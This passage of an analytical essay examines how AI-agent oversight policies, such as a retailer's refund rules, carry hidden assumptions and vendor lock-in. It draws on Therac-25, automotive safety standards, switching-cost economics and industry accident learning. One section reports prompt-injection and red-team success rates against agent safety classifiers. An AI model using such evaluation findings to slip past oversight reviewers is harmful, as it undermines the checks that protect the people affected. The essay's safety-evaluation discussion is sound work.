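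The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the target area, or with X-rays, which required a much stronger beam. In lecture slides on *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Feitelson attributes the overdoses to race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events) in how the program read the operator's input. If an operator corrected the treatment mode quickly, one part of the program could register the change while another kept the old setting. The machine could then fire the stronger beam while set up for electron treatment.

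The software error that contributed to two Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, was also in an earlier model, the Therac-20. But the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop a machine from operating in a dangerous state, and these limited the error's effects. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 because it trusted the computer to do the job, according to Leveson's *Safeware*. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, which came to light only after somebody found a related bug in the Therac-20.

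The Therac-20's good record was misleading, because its interlocks protected patients from the faulty software and so made the software look safe. Leveson and Turner conclude that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

A refund policy can depend on a safeguard elsewhere in the system that nobody has noticed. A retailer's old payment service might reject any refund larger than the original purchase, so the policy's author never needed a rule about it. With a payment service that lacks this check, the same policy would let the agent refund 450 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle. Past policy decisions would not reveal the problem, because the policy engine had always allowed such refunds and the payment service had stopped them.

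### Assumptions of use

Car makers regularly face this problem because their suppliers sell the same chips and software for many vehicles. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without knowledge of the vehicle it will go into. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012) covers the idea in Part 10, which contains guidance, not requirements.

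The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, explains the procedure. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and designs the part to meet them. It also writes a safety manual listing the conditions that must hold around the part, called assumptions of use. The company that installs the part compares the supplier's assumed requirements with those of its own vehicle, then checks every assumption of use. If one doesn't hold, the company must add a safeguard or choose a different part. It should also make sure that unneeded functions are switched off, which would have stopped the alignment function from running during Ariane 5's flight.

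Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, express these promises as pairs of assumptions and guarantees. A strong contract ⟨A, G⟩ applies everywhere, so assumption A must always hold, and the part then guarantees G. A weak contract ⟨B, H⟩ adds a guarantee H in those environments where B holds as well:

- if A, then G;
- if A and B, then H.

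For the refund policy, A could be "every payment to a customer passes through the policy engine", and G could be "no payment of 500 dollars or more goes out without approval". B could be "the agent's caller cannot start a new session to reset the count", and H could be "no more than three refunds go out in an hour". A deployment that satisfies A but not B can still use the policy if it enforces the hourly limit another way.

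The retailer's full list might look like this:

| Assumption of use | What can happen if it is false | Test in the receiving deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay customers only through the refund tool | It issues store credit or calls the payment service from a script | Try to move money with every tool and credential the agent has |
| Refunds go only to the card that paid | A thief who takes over an account collects the money | Change the payout details, then request a refund |
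| The payment service rejects refunds larger than the purchase | A customer receives 450 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle | Request that refund |
| Customers sign in before the agent discusses an order | A stranger claims somebody else's refund | Request a refund with only a name and an order number |
| Few genuine refunds reach 500 dollars | Supervisors face hundreds of requests a day and stop reading them | Apply the rule to a month of past refunds and count the approvals |
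| A delayed refund does no serious harm | An engine failure leaves customers without money they need | Switch off the policy engine in a trial and trace the effects |
| One agent handles each case | Several agents each pay part of a refund that needed approval | Repeat the tests with all the agents that will work together |
| Messages resemble those used to test the guardrail model | It misses more harmful messages or blocks more harmless ones | Measure both error rates on a labelled sample of new messages |

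The retailer doesn't have to repeat every test after every move. If it changes only its vendor, its evidence about payout cards and order values probably still holds. It needs to retest whatever the new product supplies, including the ways money can leave, the behaviour after an error and the guardrail's accuracy. If it instead copies the policy to its business-accounts agent, the product stays the same but the customers and amounts change. Businesses might routinely return goods worth thousands of dollars, and a 500-dollar limit would then overwhelm the supervisors. Another company that adopts the policy should run all the tests.

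A configuration entry is more useful if it includes the reason behind it. *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes an attempt to put aircraft GPS receivers into spacecraft. The documentation explained how the software worked but often not why. Some design problems didn't show up in aircraft, which fly for hours at most, but could appear on much longer space flights. Testing and fixing the software took far more time and money than the project had planned. Similarly, if a retailer records only "limit: 500", people who later reuse the configuration won't know whether the number came from the size of a typical order, the terms of an insurance policy or somebody's guess.

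Leveson and Weiss suggest that engineers reuse specifications instead of code. They argue that writing the code is a small part of the work and that a specification is safer to change. This advice suits agent policies well because a model can now draft Cedar rules from written requirements. The retailer could move its requirements, reasons, assumptions and tests, and generate new rules for each deployment.

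Any such list is limited to the assumptions somebody has noticed. A company that didn't know where its code came from would have struggled to list the Therac software's dependence on hardware interlocks. Agents also change faster than car parts, since a vendor can replace the model behind a guardrail at any time. Leveson says operators have to keep checking their assumptions while a system is in use. For the refund agent, a new tool or payment service should trigger the relevant tests even if the policy hasn't moved.

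### Rules and local authority

A deployment can satisfy all these technical assumptions and still lack permission to act. In *What should survive when you change AI tools*, Rajiv (2026) distinguishes between preserving a governing rule and establishing authority in the new environment. A rule such as "publication requires approval of the reviewed document" should stay readable after the move, but the new environment still needs valid credentials, the right account, trusted settings and an actual approval for that document.

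In Rajiv's constructed example, a team changes agent clients while preparing release notes. Every file is copied unaltered, but the copied rule only specifies what approval is needed, and the new client has no approval for this document. The team can keep drafting if it has permission to, but it can't publish.

The same distinction applies to the refund desk. A rule that "a supervisor must approve" can move to the business-accounts agent, but the consumer team's supervisors may have no authority over business accounts. Somebody has to decide who has that authority and connect those people to the approval system. A record that a supervisor approved one refund last month also should not count as permission for a new one.

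Rajiv also warns teams against treating a test result from the old client as proof about the new one. Matching files prove only that the copy is accurate. The team should use a disposable target to test an action that the rule allows, one that it denies, and one where the checking software fails. The last case matters because, according to OpenAI's documentation, which Rajiv checked in September 2026, an error in an MCP hook does not block the operation. If nobody has run the test, Rajiv would record the result as "UNKNOWN", which can't satisfy a required check.

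### One flaw in many deployments

If many companies copy the same configuration, they also copy its mistakes. In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists made this argument about Microsoft's operating systems in the report *CyberInsecurity*. Most of the world's computers ran the same software, so one virus or worm could attack most of them at once. The report compared this to a monoculture in farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop, and called for more variety.

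In an example with invented numbers, ten retailers write their own refund policies, and each policy independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a fraudster could exploit. On average, one retailer is exposed, and the chance that all ten are exposed is one in ten billion. If all ten instead adopt a shared, better-tested policy with a 2% chance of a flaw, the average falls to 0.2 retailers, but the chance that all ten are exposed rises to 2%, and a single trick would work against them all. Each retailer is safer with the shared policy, but an insurer that covers all ten might be more worried.

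Companies can have an incentive to share configurations even when sharing makes them worse off as a group. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers who could judge job applicants themselves or use a common algorithm that was more accurate than any one employer. They showed that each employer could gain by choosing the algorithm, even though employers as a group could make worse hires than if they had all used their own judgement. When employers judge independently, one can hire a good applicant whom another overlooked, but when they share an algorithm, they all overlook the same person. The result depends on employers competing for the same applicants, so it doesn't apply directly to refund policies. The incentive is similar, though, because a retailer that copies the best available policy has little reason to consider the risk it adds for everyone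 else.

Variety provides less protection than the invented numbers suggest, because separately written programs don't fail independently. Leveson cites experiments in which versions of a program written by different teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Ten retailers that asked the same model to draft their policies would probably get even less variety.

The main advantage of a shared configuration is that a problem found by one company can be fixed for all of them. If a retailer finds that its policy doesn't account for simultaneous refunds, a maintainer can correct the common version before the other nine companies lose money. With ten separate policies, each company would have to learn of the problem and check its own rules for it.

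That advantage depends on the correction reaching every copy. Rajiv points out that an old copy can remain in use after the source has changed, so users need to check which version they are running. Maintainers may also leave a flaw alone because it doesn't affect their current users. Leveson and Weiss quote an account of the GPS project in which vendors judged errors to have "no impact" and left them in place, and the errors spread to later products where they could matter. Even a prompt repair may leave other problems behind. Leveson and Turner recount that AECL's Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985 in response to an earlier overdose, and that it overdosed a patient there that December.

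A retailer could keep the shared policy and reduce the risk of a common flaw by setting a daily refund cap at its payment service, with software and administrators separate from the policy's. Like the Therac-20's interlocks, the cap would limit the damage if the policy failed. The retailer would need to add the cap to the list of assumptions and test it separately, so that it didn't hide a fault in the policy.

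### Confidential details

A configuration also reveals a good deal about the company that wrote it. The refund policy names internal tools, accounts and network gateways, and perhaps supervisors. A list of forbidden files shows an attacker where the valuable ones are. Uchibeke's passport format hides only the spending limits, by keeping them out of the shared rules.

The assumptions of use may be even more sensitive. A thief who reads that "the policy does not check the payout account, because the payment service does" learns which system to attack. But a company can't just delete such notes before sharing the policy, because another user needs them to install it safely. Leveson and Weiss list proprietary information among the things that make software reuse hazardous, because it can keep the new user from doing a proper hazard analysis.

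Rajiv recommends sharing test cases that reproduce a failure without private data. The retailer could publish the case of a refund to a recently changed account, with invented customers and amounts, alongside a legitimate refund that should succeed. It could also turn each assumption into an instruction for the recipient, such as "confirm that refunds can go only to the original card", without revealing how its own systems work. The retailer can be less cautious when it changes vendors, because the new vendor will need to connect to many of the same systems and can sign a confidentiality agreement.

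## Who gains and who loses when oversight policies are proprietary?

A retailer that has built up 400 rules for one vendor's agent will hesitate to switch, even to a better product. The vendor can profit from that hesitation, but it must first compete with other vendors to sign the retailer, which may therefore recover some of the money through better initial terms. Rival vendors and sellers of separate control software gain from some kinds of portability and lose from others.

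### The cost of moving 400 rules

A switching cost is what a customer must spend or risk to change vendors. It arises when a customer has made an investment that suits only its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one, according to *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics by Farrell and Klemperer (2006). Rules written in one vendor's format are such an investment.

Suppose each of the retailer's 400 rules costs 100 dollars to rewrite and retest, or 40,000 dollars in all. The retailer gains by switching only if a rival's product is better by more than 40,000 dollars, in price or quality. If it is better by only 30,000 dollars, the retailer stays with the worse product. This is called lock-in, when switching costs keep a customer with a vendor it would otherwise leave.

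With a common format, customers wouldn't have to rewrite their rules, but they would still have to retest them, because two products can apply the same rule differently. If retesting costs 40 dollars a rule, switching still costs 16,000 dollars. The rival with a 30,000-dollar advantage now wins the business, but one with a 10,000-dollar advantage still doesn't.

AI may cut the cost of rewriting rules even without a standard. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents make interoperability much cheaper because they can translate between data formats and operate interfaces designed for people. An agent could read the old vendor's settings and write equivalent rules for the new one. This would save at most the same 24,000 dollars as a common format, and someone would still have to test the results. The old vendor's contract might also prohibit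 extracting the settings this way. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, for example, bars customers from extracting data by any method the service doesn't permit.

The same agreement creates switching costs unrelated to formats. A customer that has committed to a minimum spend still owes the rest if it leaves early without cause, and one that reduces its purchases at renewal may lose its discount. The agreement lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but the customer has five business days to decide and must give 30 days' notice. A retailer that used this right would have to move about 18 rules every working day to be ready in time.

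### Low prices first, higher prices later

Vendors know that customers will become hard to lose, so they compete to sign them up. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical vendors sell to one customer over two periods and can't promise future prices. Serving the customer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and switching costs the customer *s*. The prices are:

- first period: *c*₁ − *s*
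- second period: *c*₂ + *s* (or just below it)

In the second period, the rival can't charge less than its cost, *c*₂, so the current vendor can charge almost *s* more than that without losing the customer. Both vendors foresee this profit and compete for the customer by cutting their first-period price below cost by the same amount.

If serving the retailer costs 100,000 dollars a year, the retailer pays 60,000 dollars in the first year and 140,000 in the second with a proprietary format. With a common format, it pays 84,000 and then 116,000. The total is 200,000 dollars either way, so in this model lock-in changes only when the retailer pays. Farrell and Klemperer warn against treating locked-in customers as proof that a market isn't competitive.

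They also think the simple model is misleading, because vendors often keep part of the later profit or spend it on marketing instead of discounts. On balance, they expect switching costs to raise average prices. A low price followed by a high one can also do harm, because customers buy too much at first and too little later. If a vendor charged for each action that a guardrail model reviewed, a retailer facing the second-year price might have fewer actions reviewed.

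The discount also goes to the wrong people if safety is what gets worse. A retailer that paid 40,000 dollars less in the first year got something in return for a weaker guardrail in the second, but the shoppers who lose money as a result did not. The theory covers quality as well as price, but it describes a bargain between a buyer and a seller, and many of the people an oversight policy protects are not part of that bargain.

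Some evidence indicates that switching costs affect technology purchases. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 analysis of mainframe purchases by US federal agencies in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after accounting for other reasons the two might suit each other. Agencies also used their purchasing rules to force suppliers to make their systems compatible. A large customer can do something similar by negotiating future prices and a usable export before it signs, while vendors are competing for it. A small retailer probably has to accept the standard terms.

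### Does the argument about context apply to rules?

*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O’Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that lock-in is moving from AI models to "context", the data about users and projects that makes an AI product useful, because vendors compete by accumulating context as models become more alike. Each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more users, and more users supply more data. If the data can't leave the product, this "context flywheel" makes switching harder.

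The remedy Moure and colleagues propose begins with open protocols such as MCP, which let a company change agents without losing access to its files and tools. But MCP carries only what each service chooses to expose. When they wrote in August 2025, OpenAI didn't let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. Open protocols also don't guarantee competition. Email and the web both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate email and browsers through better products and links between them.

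The argument applies only partly to oversight rules. A written rule makes switching harder, but it doesn't improve with use, so switching doesn't get harder the longer the rule is used. The 500-dollar refund limit is no better after a year than on its first day unless somebody revises it. The retailer can also read the rule and type it into another product, which it can't do with a profile that a vendor has inferred from the retailer's behaviour.

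A reviewer that learns from decisions is closer to what Moure and colleagues describe. If a vendor trained its guardrail model on the approvals of thousands of customers, each new customer could improve the reviewer for the rest. A rival with few customers would have a worse reviewer and struggle to catch up.

The size of this effect would depend on whether approvals are worth learning from. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in that product. In a study Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. A model that learned to copy such decisions would learn to approve dangerous commands. Rarer records, such as refusals, near misses and successful attacks, are probably much more valuable, and a vendor can get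 some of them by hiring people to attack its product.

Lost oversight is also harder to notice than lost memory. A user notices at once when an assistant has forgotten a year of conversations, but a retailer may not notice for months that its new reviewer misses more bad refunds. Lost memory mostly annoys the customer, who then has a reason to demand it back. Customers may put less pressure on vendors to make oversight portable because they are less likely to notice its loss.

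MCP could make oversight rules a more important source of lock-in. It makes tools and models easier to exchange, so a vendor that can no longer keep customers through its tool connections has more reason to keep them through proprietary oversight rules.

### What the customer wrote and what the vendor learned

Moure and colleagues want users to be able to take three kinds of data with them: what they provided, what a service observed them do, and inferences that materially shape their experience, such as an assistant's memory. The table applies these categories to the refund agent, with a separate row for what a vendor learns from all its customers together.

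| Kind of data | In the refund agent | Who has the stronger claim | What could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | The 400 rules and the list of supervisors | Retailer | The text |
| Observed | Records of 2,000 requests, with each supervisor's answer | Retailer, subject to shoppers' privacy | The records |
| Inferred about this retailer | "Supervisors here accept a photo as proof of damage" | Disputed | A written summary |
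| Learned from many customers | The trained reviewer | Vendor | Test results, but not the model |

The retailer's supervisors put work into those 2,000 decisions, so if the decisions improved a reviewer that the vendor now sells to others, the retailer might reasonably want something in return. But if the reviewer learned from a million decisions, the retailer supplied only 0.2% of them, and nobody can separate that share from the rest of the model. Giving the retailer a copy of the whole model might also reveal how other customers work. It is probably fairest for the retailer to take its own records and anything the vendor has inferred about it alone, and for the vendor to keep the pooled model.

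Contracts mostly support this division. Under OpenAI's services agreement, the customer owns its inputs and all outputs but gets no rights in the service. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found the same assignment of outputs in a version from August 2026. If a reviewer's verdict counts as output, the retailer owns the verdicts but no part of the model that produced them.

OpenAI also promises not to use customers' content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree, which would by default prevent it from training a reviewer on their approvals. However, it may use "feedback" without restriction or payment. A supervisor's click on "approve" looks more like content than feedback, since it is a decision about a refund rather than a comment on the product. A retailer that cares about this should have its contract specify which of the two approvals count as.

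Safety data is sometimes an exception to such promises. Anthropic's consumer terms let users opt out of training, but ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic may still train on their feedback and on conversations flagged for safety review. An archived set of Anthropic's terms mentions using flagged material to train models for its trust and safety team. The exception makes sense, because people who misuse the model could otherwise prevent their conversations from being used to detect misuse. It also lets the vendor keep learning from some of the most informative cases when it can't train on ordinary conversations. The consumer terms don't cover business customers, who have separate contracts.

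A customer might try to rebuild the reviewer by training its own model on the old reviewer's verdicts. One set of OpenAI's business terms lets customers use outputs to develop classifiers, provided they don't distribute or sell those classifiers to others. A retailer could therefore train a refund reviewer for its own use but couldn't share it with a competitor. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, prohibit customers from using its services to train competing models and from reverse engineering or duplicating them. A private refund reviewer might not compete with Anthropic, but a lawyer could argue that it duplicates part of the service.

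The retailer also has to export its approval records before it leaves. OpenAI's agreement commits the company to delete the customer's content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions. This is good for privacy, but a retailer that forgot to export its records would lose them.

### The case for keeping policies proprietary

Claude Code's auto mode shows what a vendor can build when it controls the whole product. A classifier reviews the agent's tool calls in place of a person and blocks those that look destructive or that would send data outside the company's trusted systems. In the study of 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened it in response, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A vendor that expects to keep its customers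 can spend more on this kind of work.

Lock-in doesn't necessarily fund safety. A vendor can spend the profit from captive customers on anything, and it has less reason to spend it on safety when those customers can't leave. Anthropic has stopped charging several groups of Claude Code users for the classifier. That could be the kind of introductory offer the theory predicts, or Anthropic may simply want fewer accidents and longer sessions. In either case, the company is using a better classifier to attract customers, which it could also do if customers' rules were portable.

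The benefits of integration are easier to demonstrate. Much of the improvement after Apollo's attacks came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, which a separate product might not have. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's own reviewer. But the latest Claude models let through only 0.09% on average without any reviewer, so nearly all of the difference came from the models. Codex's reviewer reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

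Integration justifies keeping the classifier with the agent, but the customer's rules can be kept separately. Anthropic's documentation already separates the two: customers describe their trusted systems and prohibited actions in ordinary prose, which the classifier takes as input. Another vendor's reviewer could use the same text, though its results might differ.

Vendors can also argue that responsibility is clearer when one company supplies everything. If the agent, the policy engine and the policy come from three sources, each supplier can blame the others for a bad refund. OpenAI's contracts reflect this concern. OpenAI promises to cover customers against intellectual-property claims, but not those that arise from combining its services with other companies' products. Under its *Service Terms*, the protection for outputs also doesn't apply if the customer disabled or didn't use relevant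 filtering or safety features. A retailer that replaced those features with a portable guardrail could lose that protection.

But these promises cover copyright and similar claims, not money that an agent pays to the wrong person. OpenAI generally caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Sierra's terms treat actions within the customer's configuration as the customer's own. Such contracts make responsibility clear mainly by placing most of it on the customer, which strengthens the customer's claim to its rules.

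The hardest objection to answer is free riding. Suppose a vendor spends a million dollars discovering which actions are dangerous and writes 50 rules against them. If a rival can copy the rules for almost nothing, it can charge less, and the first vendor may not fund more research. Copying would protect more people in the short term but may lead to fewer discoveries later.

The objection applies to the vendor's own rules, not to the 400 that the retailer wrote. Even for the vendor's rules, secrecy may not matter much. Anthropic lets any Claude Code user print the classifier's built-in rules and copy them into a settings file. A customer can include the entry `"$defaults"` in its own list to keep receiving Anthropic's updates. Without that entry, the customer's list replaces the built-in one, and the customer has to maintain every rule itself. A rival could copy the printed rules but wouldn't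 get the updates, the classifier or the tests. Anthropic apparently judged that it could share the rules and still profit from those other parts.

Farrell and Klemperer suggest cautiously overriding intellectual property when a company uses it only to enforce incompatibility and the reward is unrelated to the value of its invention. Unlike a trained classifier that catches dangerous commands, a private notation for "deny refunds of 500 dollars or more" is not a real invention, and a vendor that protects it is mainly protecting its hold on customers.

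Vendors that gave discounts to win customers would have a fair complaint about a sudden change. In the earlier example, a vendor gave the retailer a 40,000-dollar discount and expected to recover it in the second year. If a common format arrives in between, the vendor recovers only 16,000 dollars. Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge that some people may find this objectionable, but they doubt that fear of such losses would discourage useful investment, since the lost money was spent on capturing customers.

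### Why a vendor opens one layer and keeps another

Anthropic gave away MCP and Agent Skills but keeps its classifier proprietary. These choices are consistent because free tools and skills make its agent, which it can charge for, more useful. Moure and colleagues note that MCP may have increased the use of the large vendors' own chatbots by connecting them to more services. A company that supports an open protocol can still restrict access to its most valuable product. Moure and colleagues describe Anthropic temporarily cutting off the coding product Windsurf's direct access to Claude models when its rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

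Vendors would like it to be easy for customers to switch to their products and hard to switch away. Farrell and Klemperer give the example of Gillette and its rivals, which each tried to make blades that fit the others' razors and razors that accepted only their own blades. Claude Code has a command that makes it easier for customers to get started. It reads a project's files and recent commands and drafts a description of the trusted systems for the classifier. The comparison with razors isn't exact, because the description is plain text that customers can take with them, but the command doesn't write rules for Codex, a competing agent.

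A company can also lose its portable rules without any vendor withholding them, because a new product can lead it to stop maintaining them. Garner Health, a healthcare company, turned on auto mode for all 550 employees and, according to Anthropic, no longer depends on hand-curated lists of permitted commands. The classifier may well be safer than those lists, but a company can take a list to another vendor, and a list soon goes out of date if nobody maintains it.

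Smaller rivals have the most to gain from a common format, because they can't grow large without winning customers who already have a vendor. They can survive on new customers for a while, especially if established vendors keep prices high to profit from existing ones. They can also offer to pay for migration, but then they bear the $40,000 cost themselves. A rival may lose enthusiasm for open formats once it has captive customers of its own. Until then, promising that customers can leave easily can help it win business, because they will worry less about future prices.

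Portability doesn't always lower prices. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model in which two companies each make every component of a system. Suppose vendor A spends 60,000 dollars to supply an agent and 100,000 to supply its controls, while vendor B's costs are the reverse. If customers must buy both from one vendor, competition drives the price down to each vendor's total cost of 160,000 dollars. If customers can mix the products, A sells the agent and B sells the controls, each for just under the other vendor's cost of 100,000 dollars. The combination costs 40,000 dollars less to supply, but the vendors keep that saving and the customer pays almost 40,000 dollars more.

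The result can reverse when a third vendor enters. If it can supply either part for 70,000 dollars, a customer who mixes products pays about 140,000 dollars instead of 160,000 for a package. Customers should therefore want several competing suppliers of both agents and controls, and a format that lets them combine the two.

### Lock-in to the control software

Companies that sell separate control software have a strong interest in agents being interchangeable. TrueFoundry advertises a control plane, which is software for managing agents built on several frameworks from one place. It runs inside the customer's own cloud network, and the customer can attach its own guardrails as web services. TrueFoundry presents this as a way to avoid the lock-in of a closed marketplace. Economists would call such a product a converter, and Farrell and Klemperer note that third parties may supply converters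 when the main vendors won't make their products compatible.

A converter can create lock-in of its own. Suppose the retailer moves its 400 rules into a control product at the usual cost of 40,000 dollars. Each time it changes agent vendors after that, it only has to retest the rules, which costs 16,000 dollars. After three changes it has spent 88,000 dollars, compared with 120,000 without the control product. But if the control vendor raises its prices and the retailer has to rewrite the rules to leave, the total reaches 128,000 dollars, before any subscription fees. If the rules were in an open language that another control product could run, leaving would cost only the 16,000 dollars for retesting, and the total would be 104,000.

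Standards for moving between control products are still immature. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* reports that OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, has only experimental conventions for AI agents. These conventions cover model calls and tool calls, but not yet which business policy applied to each call. A retailer that switches control vendors could therefore bring a log of its agent's refunds but have no standard record of the rule that allowed each one.

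Control vendors also have mixed incentives about standards. They want agent vendors to provide standard points where outside software can block an action, because their own products depend on those points. They have less reason to want a standard format for the rules themselves, which would make it easy for customers to leave. Geordie is an encouraging exception, since it lets customers import and export policies in Microsoft's formats. Before buying a control product, the retailer could export a few of its rules from it, load them into a competing product and run its refund tests there.

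## Does lock-in slow what an industry learns about safety?

Lock-in may also make other companies less safe. Suppose a retailer loses money when its agent approves three simultaneous payments that together exceed a cap. The retailer then writes a rule that counts requested payments toward the cap, not just completed ones. The rule is in its vendor's format, so a competitor that uses another vendor can't load it and could later lose money in the same way.

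If this happens often, lock-in slows safety learning across the industry. Nobody appears to have measured this effect among companies that use AI agents. Studies of older industries show that companies learn from one another's accidents, though often because an investigator or regulator passed on the lesson. Hospitals are the closest comparison, because many buy the same safety rules and run them on different vendors' software. Their results vary greatly, and the choice of vendor explains little of the difference.

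### From one incident to the next

Five things have to happen before the first retailer's loss can protect the competitor. A portable format helps mainly with the last.

| Step | What can go wrong | Would a portable format help? |
|---|---|---|
| A company finds the cause of an incident | It blames an employee or the model and looks no further | No |
| It writes a rule that would have prevented the incident | The rule covers only that exact case | No |
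| It tells other companies | It keeps quiet to protect its reputation, or its contract forbids it to speak | No |
| Other companies decide to act | They think it couldn't happen to them | A little, because acting takes less work |
| They add the rule to their own agents | Their product uses another format, or doesn't supply the facts the rule needs | Yes for the format, no for the facts |

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a 2018 review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, groups the causes of such learning under the three headings in its title. Portability mostly improves a company's ability to learn from an incident. The company still needs the opportunity, which means hearing about the incident, and the motivation to learn from it.

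A portable rule can also stay secret: the first retailer could write its rule in an open language such as Cedar and show it to nobody. Or it could publish one paragraph explaining that a cap should count requested payments, which an engineer could use to write the rule for any product that keeps the necessary records.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 other retailers have the same weakness. Twenty hear about the loss, and ten of them decide to act. Six of the ten use a different vendor, and two of those six put the job off because they would have to write the rule from scratch. Eight retailers therefore fix the weakness, while all ten would if the rule were portable. If all 100 heard about the loss and behaved in the same proportions, 40 would fix the weakness without a portable rule and 50 with one. In this example, publicity leads to more fixes than portability does, but it also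 raises the gain from portability from two retailers to ten.

Lock-in can also make a company lose its own lessons. If the first retailer changes vendors and leaves its rule behind, it may repeat its mistake. Portability helps more directly here, because the retailer already knows about the incident and doesn't need another company to share it.

Hospitals that replace their patient-record software run a similar risk, though the evidence is mixed. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a systematic review, describes one large health system where safety reports about children's medication rose fivefold, then returned to normal within about three months. Some of that rise may have come from staff reporting more problems while the software was new. An analysis of Medicare data in the same review found no link between changing systems and adverse safety events.

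However, a single vendor can spread a lesson faster than an open format would by updating its customers' rules automatically, as Anthropic can with Claude Code's built-in ones. A vendor with thousands of customers might see the same fraud several times in a week and block it for all of them, whereas each user of a portable rule has to find and load it. This works only for the vendor's own customers, and only if they report what went wrong. Lessons might therefore spread quickly in a market with a few large vendors, even if lock-in is strong. A common format would help more where there are dozens of small vendors.

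### Airlines, railroads and coal mines

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Two coders read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan then used regression to find what predicted an airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, controlling for factors such as its size, age and profitability.

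Airlines improved most when their past problems had varied causes. The measure of variety was

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. H is zero if every cause is of the same kind, and it rises as the causes spread over more categories. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's recent events went with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. The average rate was about four. By contrast, past errors of one type didn't reduce later errors of that type, except in accidents with a single cause.

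Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied problems push an airline to look for underlying causes. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on the engines. The airline eventually noticed that both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying because its culture put so much weight on leaving on time. A rule against each error would not have addressed that underlying cause. Similarly, if the first retailer lost money because it launched its agent without proper tests, a shared rule about simultaneous payments would pass on only part of the lesson.

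The evidence that airlines learned from each other is weaker. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience by the total distance all US airlines had flown. Only airlines with several types of aircraft improved as that total grew. They had about two fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures each time it doubled. A stricter version of the model gives an effect more than twice as large, so the size is uncertain. The total also rises steadily with time, so it reflects better technology and tighter regulation as well as lessons from other airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with varied fleets were more likely to have departments that analysed industry data. If that's right, small companies have the most to gain from lessons they can use without analysing the data themselves.

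A lesson can fail to spread even when it needs no translation. British Airways and Air France both flew Concorde. In 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector, and after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had never made them.

Freight railroads also learned from one another, but how much they did so depended on their accident rates. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aspired to, it benefited more from other railroads' experience and less from its own. A railroad near its target learned mainly from its own experience. By analogy, a retailer satisfied with its agent's record may ignore someone else's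 rule, even if the rule is easy to load.

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, used data from the same industry and period to examine how the lessons travelled. They distinguished four routes:

- a railroad analyses its own accidents;
- it imitates another railroad's response to an accident;
- it follows an outside agency's recommendations about a particular accident;
- it obeys new regulations based on patterns across many accidents.

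Railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, through agencies' recommendations and regulation. This is good evidence that lessons can spread without portable rules. But agent products have less in common than US railroads did. The railroads already shared standards for track and rolling stock, so a recommendation written for one could usually apply to the rest.

The clearest estimates come from Peter Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), which covers fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to a summary from BYU, Madsen's university, the data include 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% for two years. The effect then faded and disappeared after about five years. Across all US mines, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another by only 2.5 to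 3%.

The 2.5% reduction across the industry probably saved more lives than the 85% reduction at a single mine, because it applied to so many mines. An average mine had a fatal accident only once every 250 years, so an 85% reduction for two years prevents less than a hundredth of an accident. The whole industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction prevents roughly one a year while it lasts. These estimates are rough, since the mines that have accidents are probably more dangerous than average. A small effect across a whole industry is also hard to separate from other changes. But learning from others would still matter more in total even if its true effect were a tenth as large.

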